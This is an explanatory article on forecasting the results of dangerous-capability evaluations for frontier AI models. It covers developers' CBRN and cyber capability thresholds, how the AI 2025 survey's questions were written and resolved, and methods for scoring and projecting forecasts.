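# Forecasting the results of dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier AI models

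## What is being predicted, and why it is needed in advance

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. These evaluations focus mostly on whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with attacks on computer networks. The results inform the developer's safety framework, a document that sets out how dangerous a model has to become before stronger safeguards apply.

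Building those safeguards takes time, so developers, governments and outside forecasters try to predict evaluation results. The idea is about as old as the frameworks. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed forecasting, along with tracking and evaluation, among the company's ways of dealing with catastrophic risk.

### Four kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions that software can mark. A harmless example is ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, in which the model has to spot errors inserted into public laboratory protocols. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that question sets made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's published biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Question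 sets are the natural thing to forecast because they are the only kind of evaluation whose results are easy to compare across companies and over time.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal. In a common cyber exercise, testers hide a short string of text on a practice computer, give the model a command line, and see whether it can get past the computer's defences and return the string. The result is easy to mark, but it depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance.

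Trials with human participants measure whether people do better with the model than without it. For example, to test whether a model helps people grow a culture of baker's yeast, testers might split volunteers with no laboratory training into two groups, give both internet access, and let only one use the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. In many trials, participants only write a plan, and Ho and Berg point out that these text-based trials miss the hand skills that people learn by doing.

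In expert red-teaming, a specialist spends hours or days trying to get the most out of the model and then writes a judgement. A network engineer might ask it to help repair a broken mail server, question every vague answer, and report where the advice matched an experienced colleague's. This judgement is an opinion, sometimes only one person's. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecasting essay, a single expert did the red-teaming when Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4 against the more severe of the company's two weapons thresholds.

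### From results to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that most set such thresholds and have developers compare evaluation results with them. Anthropic describes its original policy as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain capability, then stricter safeguards follow. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, so the resulting safeguards now depend partly on other companies.

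Deciding whether the "if" has been met takes judgment, because no published table converts a score into a level. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests might miss new risks or be triggered too early. It instead asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still says that the company cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. People weigh the scores, the trials and the red-teamers' reports together. The company then makes a threshold determination, which is a formal statement that a model has reached the threshold or that the company will treat it as if it had.

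Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows why the second half of that definition matters. Anthropic applied stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help a novice build a weapon. It did not claim that the model could do so. Under this rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. A forecaster then has to predict when developers will no longer be able to show this, which may happen well before anyone has evidence of danger.

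### What the levels mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it. OpenAI was still using these ratings on 5 November, when it released a security model covered in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

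Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026 uses the terms "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons production. The company's model documentation uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2. Two third-party summaries, *CB Threat Models* and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, match these labels to the policy's text. The policy has no threshold for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, has critical capability levels for both CBRN and cyber.

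| Developer | Level | A model reaches it if it can |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | substantially help novices create or obtain dangerous weapons |
| OpenAI | Critical, biological and chemical | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention |
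| OpenAI | Critical, cyber | discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, largely unsupervised, once it has suitable tools and access |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
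| Anthropic | CB-2 | stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | give enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

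The OpenAI rows paraphrase *AI and Biological Risk* for biology and chemistry and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* for cyber.

Phrases like "enough uplift" and "significantly help" leave plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic has defined its wording most precisely, at least for CB-2. The test is whether a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, could use the model to do end-to-end work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Small number" means something like hundreds, and "otherwise" means, for instance, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The test covers weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

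Older forecasts use older labels. CBRN-3, the predecessor of CB-1, also concerned people with basic technical backgrounds. CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, was the predecessor of CB-2 and concerned substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The wording of CB-2 changed in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it may be one, but forecasts about CB-2 made before and after it refer to different text.

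The term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) causes a different confusion. In Anthropic's first policy, it covered both models and safeguards. Since October 2024, ASL-3 has meant a package of protections, and the current policy uses the term only for protections on existing models. Many people still say "an ASL-3 model" when they mean one that has crossed the CBRN-3 capability threshold.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, at the point from which a later model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is. A model that passes the alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level, but staff and outside experts examine it more closely and draw up a response plan, which usually means safeguards. If they judge that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from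 the critical level, they may just move the alert threshold. The April 2026 version of its framework also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe harm.

### Score, uplift and determination

Someone forecasting "dangerous capabilities" can be predicting a test score, the uplift that a trial measures in people, or whether a model will be judged to have crossed a capability threshold. The three are only loosely related, so a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another.

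Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on a biology question set is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret because question sets leave out so much of real laboratory work. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting virology protocols, the most informative of the common ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own sub-fields, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent in 2025. The o3 score does not measure uplift, which here means how much the model would improve a novice's performance in the laboratory.

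Measured uplift doesn't settle the determination either. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how a hypothetical adversary might acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with the internet alone, about half of the fivefold mark that Anthropic had set for significant additional risk. Ho and Berg note that this mark is odd, because the internet group scored 25 per cent and a fivefold improvement would be 125 per cent. Someone who correctly predicted a result below five might easily have gone on to predict, wrongly, that safeguards would stay as they were.

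In an invented example, a forecaster predicts a model's score accurately but gets the developer's determination wrong. In January, the best model answers 45 per cent of a troubleshooting question set correctly, while human experts average 70. The forecaster predicts that the best model in June will reach 60 per cent. She gives only a 10 per cent chance that its developer will declare the novice-weapons threshold crossed by then, because she expects the company to wait until a model matches the experts. In June, the new model scores 61. But the company's red-teamers report that it can diagnose a failed experiment from a user's photographs, which the question set did not test, and a human trial that might have eased their concern is still months from finished. The company decides that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The forecaster missed the score by only one point,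 but she put 90 per cent on the wrong determination because she misjudged how the company would decide.

Score forecasts are still useful because scores are frequent, cheap to obtain and fairly objective, so forecasters can often check their predictions against them. Determinations are what trigger safeguards, but they are rare and depend on how a few people interpret mixed evidence. Uplift is closest to what people are worried about, but it is the most expensive of the three to measure.

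### Why the notice has to come early

An evaluation tests a model that already exists. By the time the results are in, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are stored on servers and could be stolen, and the release may be close. A company can't put all the necessary protections in place in the week after a test shows dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for example, include classifiers that screen for dangerous use, access controls for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways around the defences, and security measures.

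Evaluations may give developers less than a week's notice of a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that evaluations of Astra, a model then in development, had shown significant advances "over the past few days". The night before, the company had concluded from these evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the preliminary evidence on Astra had made the company's work on safeguards more urgent.

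Developers also need protections ready earlier than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review between each stage and the next, so some protections have to be ready before the company's own employees can use a model for practical work, let alone the public. A developer that isn't ready can wait, but it risks falling behind in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its protections.

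Developers have tried to use the evaluations themselves for advance warning. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its early warning evaluations often enough to know before a model reached a critical level. Anthropic's original method included a sixfold safety buffer, but the company dropped it in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Setting a buffer also requires a forecast, because its size depends on how much better the next model will be.

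### Medians, probabilities and superforecasters

A median forecast is the date or quantity that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. *AI and Biological Risk* gives late 2026 as its median for AI that can help experts develop novel biological weapons. Survey organisers often report a different kind of median, the middle answer among all those they received, which can hide a great deal of disagreement.

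A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, usually by a deadline. The same essay cites a forecasting platform's 37 per cent probability that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025. The essay was written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, by which time Claude Opus 4 had been running under ASL-3 protections for months. The figure is puzzling unless the forecasters thought that precautionary protections might not count.

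Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They need no expertise in biology or computer security, and researchers often question them alongside specialists to see whether the two groups agree. *AI and Biological Risk* summarises a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which superforecasters and expert biologists estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe. Their median estimates were close, at 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 0.3 per cent for biologists. When asked to suppose that AI had matched a top team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 0.7 per cent and the biologists raised theirs to 1.5 per cent.

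## Writing a question that a later result can settle, and scoring the answers

A prediction that AI models will soon be "dangerous at hacking" is too vague to be proved wrong. A checkable forecast needs a question with a definite answer and a rule for finding that answer. Forecasters call it "resolution" when they decide, under stated criteria, what the answer turned out to be.

The AI 2025 survey is a useful example because its organisers published the wording and the answers, and several people later reviewed what had gone wrong. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers asked 11 questions about the situation on 31 December 2025: the best scores on five benchmarks,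 OpenAI's risk ratings in four areas, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

The benchmark closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. To make the question "What will be the best score on Cybench?" precise enough, the organisers also had to specify the version of the test, which systems count and how much help they can have, the starting value, the dates, who decides the result, and what happens if the test changes.

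### What the question has to fix

Benchmarks can change between the forecast and the scoring. Some Cybench tasks might be replaced to keep the set current, so the organisers tied their question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024. In December 2024, people also forecast scores on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the survey's results with the organisers, notes that a major update in July 2025 changed most of those tasks before anyone checked the forecasts. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live data from the web.

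Most of the detailed rules concern which AI systems are eligible. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* reproduces these rules for a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. Any AI system counted, with any tools or prompting, as long as it had no systematic unfair advantage over the human teams and its computing cost no more than a human's wages for the same work. A system could make up to ten attempts at each task and keep the best, because hacking competitions usually let teams submit more than once. The organisers would adjust or disqualify a result if there was evidence that the tasks had leaked into the model's training data and substantially raised its score.

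Allowing ten attempts was a judgement call, and the organisers chose differently for other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, they accepted only one attempt, because a working programmer cannot see the hidden tests used to mark the answer. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, they accepted a result that kept the best of 128 attempts, because all 128 together still cost less than the human experts. Each choice is defensible, but "best score" meant something different on each benchmark, and a forecaster who didn't read the detailed rules could be far off for that reason alone.

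The cost limit also needs a method of calculation, because a model that solves only the easy tasks should not get the budget of a person who solves them all. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, from the next year's survey, includes one. Suppose ten tasks would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100 in human wages, and an AI system solves six. The resolver adds up the wages for the six cheapest tasks, which total $210. Each of the four unsolved tasks then counts as $60, the cost of the most expensive of those six, which adds $240. The result is eligible if the whole run cost no more than $450.

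The question writer has to settle both the deadline and the date on which people answer. The deadline can be ambiguous, for example when a company releases a model in December and somebody tests it in January. The 2026 question leaves such cases to the resolver's discretion. The answer date matters because later forecasters know more. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, jumped from 2 to 24 per cent. This made the existing median forecast for the end of 2025 out of date before 2024 ended. Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives separate rankings for the 138 people who answered before the announcement and the 275 who answered after it, as well as a ranking of all 413.

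Forecasting sites deal with this differently, by scoring the forecast that stands at a set time, so forecasters gain nothing by waiting for the news. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a copy of one of the survey's risk questions, opened on 4 December 2024 and had a "spot scoring time" five days later.

A starting value, the best known result when people make their forecasts, has to come from the same kind of measurement as the final result. The 24 per cent starting value for FrontierMath was OpenAI's own figure, but Epoch AI's measurements settled the question, and the highest score Epoch AI got from o3 was 18.7 per cent. The starting value for the revenue question was out of date. The organisers gave $4.7 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, using an August figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer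 $6.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote afterwards that she had probably just multiplied the given figure by a reasonable-seeming growth rate. She predicted about $17 billion, and the answer was over $30 billion. The same growth rate applied to $6.4 billion would have given roughly $23 billion, so the old figure accounts for about half of her miss. The rest came from underestimating growth. Epoch AI calculated that revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

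Someone also has to decide how each question resolves. For Cybench, the named source was AI Digest, but in practice Lifland made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method. He also forecast, so he kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous. The choice of source also affects what people are predicting. The best published score depends on what companies test and publish, as well as on what their models can do. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found that many expected developers to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they might bring unwelcome scrutiny. The best RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if anyone had run them.

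For questions about weapons, the developer is the obvious choice to decide the answer because it has the best information, but it also has a stake in it. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* uses developers' reports unless people come to distrust them, in which case it uses independent ones. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* names outside bodies, including the British and American AI safety institutes, and resolves "yes" if any one of them states that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts. The developer therefore can't block a "yes", but each additional body makes "yes" easier to reach, and a forecaster should allow for that.

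Finally, the question writer has to say what happens if the measure changes. In the 2026 question, the resolver uses the latest official version of the index, and may convert the scores or declare the question ambiguous if their meaning has changed. Even a small change can produce a result that fits none of the possible answers. Cotra notes that the winning Cybench result was 32 tasks out of 39, because Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40. That is 82 per cent, which left no room for dispute. But Manifold had divided the possible answers into bands on the assumption of 40 tasks, with one band ending at 85 per cent and the next starting at 87.5. A model that solved 34 of 39 would have scored 87.2 per cent, which is between the two bands.

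### How the forecasts compared with the results

The organisers recruited respondents mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so the sample was not representative of any wider group. According to Epoch AI, 73 per cent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People with these views were probably more likely than most to expect too much of AI in 2025.

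The table gives the median of the respondents' central estimates. The last column covers respondents who also gave a range they thought 80 per cent likely to contain the answer.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| RE-Bench (1 = a strong reference solution) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
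| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the results. The FrontierMath median of 40 per cent was near-perfect partly because it combined forecasts from before the o3 announcement, which were far too low, with later ones that were somewhat too high. The OSWorld result was 66.3 per cent when Epoch AI first published its analysis, and a later correction to 72.6 per cent roughly doubled the forecast error. The OSWorld figure in the last column may still reflect the older result.

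Forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by 20 percentage points, the largest error among the benchmarks, and Cybench was the only one that tested a dangerous capability directly. Epoch AI attributes the error to the belief that companies would not disclose high scores, and to forecasters who reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Across the five benchmarks, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it earlier, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

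The organisers took the risk ratings from OpenAI's original 2023 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the framework's four areas as cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy (roughly, the ability to act without human direction). OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every area before applying safeguards. The survey asked whether any OpenAI model would, by the end of 2025, be rated one level above the highest rating so far.

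| Area | Rating at the start | Rating asked about | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium or above | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High or above | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium or above | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High or above | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

The median respondent leaned toward the correct outcome for cybersecurity and autonomy but toward the wrong one for the weapons question. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to devise a new kind of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but wrong to doubt that a model could reach High the other way, by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat.

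### A wrong starting value and a rewritten framework

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score so far was 35 per cent, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's o1 had already scored higher. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had published tests of o1 in a joint report dated December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Binksmith and colleagues acknowledged in May 2025 that o1 had scored 45 per cent in the US institute's evaluation and that they had not known about it while the survey was running. The outdated figure in the survey materials may therefore account for some of the 20-point miss.

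The error is easy to understand because most people look for the best score on public leaderboards, which don't include government test reports. But for dangerous capabilities, the highest score may well be in a report from a government institute or in a developer's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's tests and safety. A question writer needs to search those places too, and to date the starting value so forecasters can see how old it is.

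The CBRN question had a worse problem. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, before the question had resolved. The new framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved yes, because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research agent Medium in cybersecurity and its o3-mini model Medium in autonomy. In May the organisers announced that the other two questions, on CBRN and persuasion, would end as ambiguous, since the new framework had no persuasion category and tracked CBRN differently.

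The persuasion question ended without an answer, and the CBRN question resolved yes. Epoch AI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old threshold for helping people with basic training. That may be true, but the organisers had asked whether OpenAI would *report* a High rating for CBRN, and the company had no such rating to report after April. In 2025 it instead treated some models as High for biology and chemistry under the new framework, as a precaution.

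"Yes" is probably the fairer answer, because most people who gave a low probability wrongly doubted that models would help novices. But someone could have given 30 per cent because they expected OpenAI to rewrite the framework before it ever declared High, and they would be marked wrong despite predicting events rather well. One extra sentence at the start would have prevented this problem, such as "If OpenAI replaces this category, High in the category that covers biological weapons counts as yes."

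The May write-up also seems to swap two ratings of o1-preview, the baseline model. It lists Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity, but the organisers said they were asking whether the ratings would be exceeded, and they asked about High for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. Those questions fit only if o1-preview was rated Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity, as it is in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI also rated the finished o1 model Medium for biological and chemical harm, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). Readers who accept the May ratings will think that CBRN had to rise two levels in a year, and will find the 30 per cent forecast much more reasonable than it was.

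### When would Anthropic "announce" ASL-3?

Even if the framework doesn't change, a question can also fail because the company makes a different kind of announcement from the one the question's writer expected. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required a public statement by the end of 2025 that "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" asserted that a system was ASL-3.

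In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The market's creator proposed to resolve the question as yes the next morning. A trader objected that the activation was only a precaution, quoting Anthropic's statement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. The creator agreed that this was hedging and decided to wait for a final determination. The market stayed open, apparently for months, with traders putting the probability of yes at 89 per cent. Doubt about whether a precautionary activation counts may also explain the puzzling 37 per cent that *AI and Biological Risk* cites for a similar question.

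Waiting for a final determination might never have settled the question, since a rule-out standard lets a company apply the protections without ever making one. The market's definition was also out of date. It came from Anthropic's 2023 policy, when the term could still describe a model, so traders were betting on a statement that Anthropic no longer had any reason to make. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" when the newsletter asked about a promise in it.

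Other markets from the same period had similar problems. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* took bets on a level that was "not yet defined", according to the market's description. In Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which covered every developer's models, a trader asked whether any ASL-3 model would count or only one that Anthropic's rules would have barred from release. The creator answered that any ASL-3 model would count, but reserved the right to change the details later.

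A better version would have split the ASL-3 question in two. The first, "Will Anthropic activate ASL-3 protections for any model?", resolved the day Claude Opus 4 came out. The second, "Will Anthropic state that a model has passed the threshold that requires ASL-3 protections?", has a lower probability, and some readers will care only about that one.

FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* resolves yes if, by 21 May 2027, Anthropic either formally states that a model has crossed a higher threshold or activates equivalent safeguards. Even this wording did not fit every case. According to FutureSearch, whose forecasts are machine-made, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. FutureSearch did not count the statement because Anthropic based it on the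 company's overall acceleration and expected progress and named no model.

### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

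Squaring the error means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70 per cent likely. If she says 70, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100, she expects 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. In general, a person who believes *p* and states *q* expects a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Without the squaring, the same forecaster would expect an error of 0.42 for saying 70 and 0.30 for saying 100, so she would do best to exaggerate.

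Three of the survey's risk questions resolved, all as yes. An imaginary person who gave the median answer to each would have these squared errors:

- cybersecurity, at 60 per cent: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- CBRN, at 30 per cent: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- autonomy, at 65 per cent: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225

The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.2575. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone with no knowledge of AI could get by answering 50 per cent each time.

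The respondents' score does not show that they knew nothing. Suppose that 60, 30 and 65 per cent were exactly the right probabilities and that the three events were independent. A forecaster who gave those probabilities would still score above 0.25 about two times in five, which is worse than answering 50 per cent to every question. This happens whenever the CBRN rating rises (30 per cent of the time) and when none of the three ratings rises (about 10 per cent of the time).

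The three ratings were also not independent, because they all came from one company in one year. A model that reasons better and uses tools better is likely to change several ratings at once. If OpenAI has a strong year, everyone who leaned towards "no" is wrong three times for essentially one reason, so the three questions provide less information than three unrelated ones would. Even much larger sets can be too small. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a trial of an AI forecasting system on 64 market questions, whose authors said this was too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

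With so few questions, the resolver's decisions can affect the score more than the forecasters' skill does. The same forecasts can look respectable or worse than useless depending on how the resolver reads one question. If the CBRN question had been resolved as ambiguous, as the organisers expected in May, the median answers would have scored 0.14 on the other two questions. If the organisers had read their wording strictly and resolved it as no, the median answers would have scored 0.12 on all three.

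### Scoring a range

The Cybench result was a number, so the survey asked for a central estimate and, optionally, an 80 per cent range. The central estimate is easy to score by its distance from the result. An estimate of 62 against a result of 82 has an error of 20 points. But this score treats a forecaster who was sure of 62 the same as one who thought anything from 40 to 90 was possible, and a developer deciding how early to build safeguards needs to know how sure the forecaster was.

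If people judge their own uncertainty well, then over many questions about 80 per cent of their 80 per cent ranges should contain the result. In the survey, the share averaged 81 per cent over the five benchmarks and 77 per cent over all seven numerical questions. Both figures are close to 80 per cent, but they rest on only seven results. Every Cybench forecast was scored against the same result, 82 per cent, so if the year had gone differently, a large share of the ranges would have missed together. The ranges also came from a keen minority, and only 130 of the 345 people who answered on Cybench gave a valid one.

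Counting also lets a forecaster cheat by giving enormous ranges. The interval score discourages this by penalising width. For an 80 per cent range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. If the result is 82, someone who said 50 to 90 scores 40. Someone who said 45 to 75 scores 100, made up of 30 for the width and 70 for missing by seven points. Someone who said 0 to 100 also scores 100, so a narrow miss with a tighter range does no worse here than a range too wide to commit to anything.

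If the forecaster gives a probability for each band of possible scores, we can treat each boundary between bands as a yes-or-no forecast and average the Brier scores. Statisticians call this the ranked probability score. For example, an early cash-prize version of Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* had six bands. Manifold closed it in February 2025, when it shut down cash betting, and froze the prices. The frozen prices imply an 88 per cent chance of a result in a band above 47.5 per cent, 79 per cent for above 60, 62 per cent for above 72.5, 42 per cent for above 85, and 19 per cent for a perfect score. With a result of 82 per cent, the first three forecasts come out as yes and the last two as no, and the average of the five squared errors is 0.083.

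Dividing the money equally among the six bands would have scored 0.106, so the traders did slightly better than an equal split, though there were only seven of them and this was a single question. Their middle estimate fell in the band from 75 to 85 per cent, which contained the result, while the median of the much larger survey was 62 per cent. A score based only on the most likely band would not have reflected this, because the traders gave the highest probability, 23 per cent, to the band above.

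## Projecting scores from earlier models

A forecaster can extend the trend in past scores rather than judge how hard a test looks, which is what some survey respondents did with Cybench. This takes little effort, and anyone can check the working. But the forecaster has to make several choices, and some of them can change the forecast by ten percentage points or more.

### Fitting a curve and extending it

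The forecaster first chooses an input, a variable she expects the score to rise with. Release dates are the easiest to find. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is closer to a cause of progress, but the developers of most frontier models no longer publish it. She could also use a general capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number, but then she would also need to forecast the index.

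A forecaster who wants to predict the best score keeps only the models that set a record when they came out. She then fits an S-shaped curve to their scores over time, because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly while almost every question is too hard, faster through the middle, and slowly again once only the hardest questions remain.

A straight line is easier to fit than an S-curve, so forecasters convert scores to logits before fitting. If *p* is the score as a fraction, its logit is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds, or successes per failure. A score of 50 per cent has a logit of 0, 80 per cent has 1.39, and 20 per cent has −1.39. The logit grows without limit as the score approaches 100 per cent, so a straight line can keep rising without predicting a score above 100 per cent. To turn a logit *x* back into a score, the forecaster calculates 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which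 turns the straight line into an S-curve.

Suppose the best score on an imaginary benchmark was 20 per cent in January 2024, 33 per cent in July and 50 per cent in January 2025. The odds were 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so they doubled every six months, and the logits (−1.39, −0.69 and 0) lie on a straight line. If the line continues, the score reaches 80 per cent in January 2026 (a logit of 1.39) and 94 per cent in January 2027 (a logit of 2.77). A straight line through the raw percentages also gives about 80 per cent for January 2026, but about 110 per cent for January 2027.

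On the logit scale, going from 97 to 99 per cent counts for about as much as going from 50 to 75, so a few faulty questions can bend the fitted line when scores are near the top. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent have no finite logit. The forecaster also has to decide what the highest achievable score is. If 8 per cent of the questions have wrong answers in the marking key, scores will probably level off near 92 per cent, and a curve that approaches 100 will end up too high.

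Finally, the forecaster states the projection's error. She can estimate it by backtesting, which means hiding the newest models' scores, fitting the curve to the older ones, and measuring how far the hidden scores are from it. The usual summary is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. She can also bootstrap, which means refitting the curve thousands of times on random resamples of the same models to see how much the projection varies. Both methods use only existing models, so they can't account for a later change in how developers improve models.

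### Where the methods came from

These projections grew out of scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as its developer adds compute and data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reviews this history and adds new methods. Scaling laws held over many orders of magnitude, but the abilities people care about more than text prediction, such as answering chemistry questions or breaking into a server, have been much harder to forecast.

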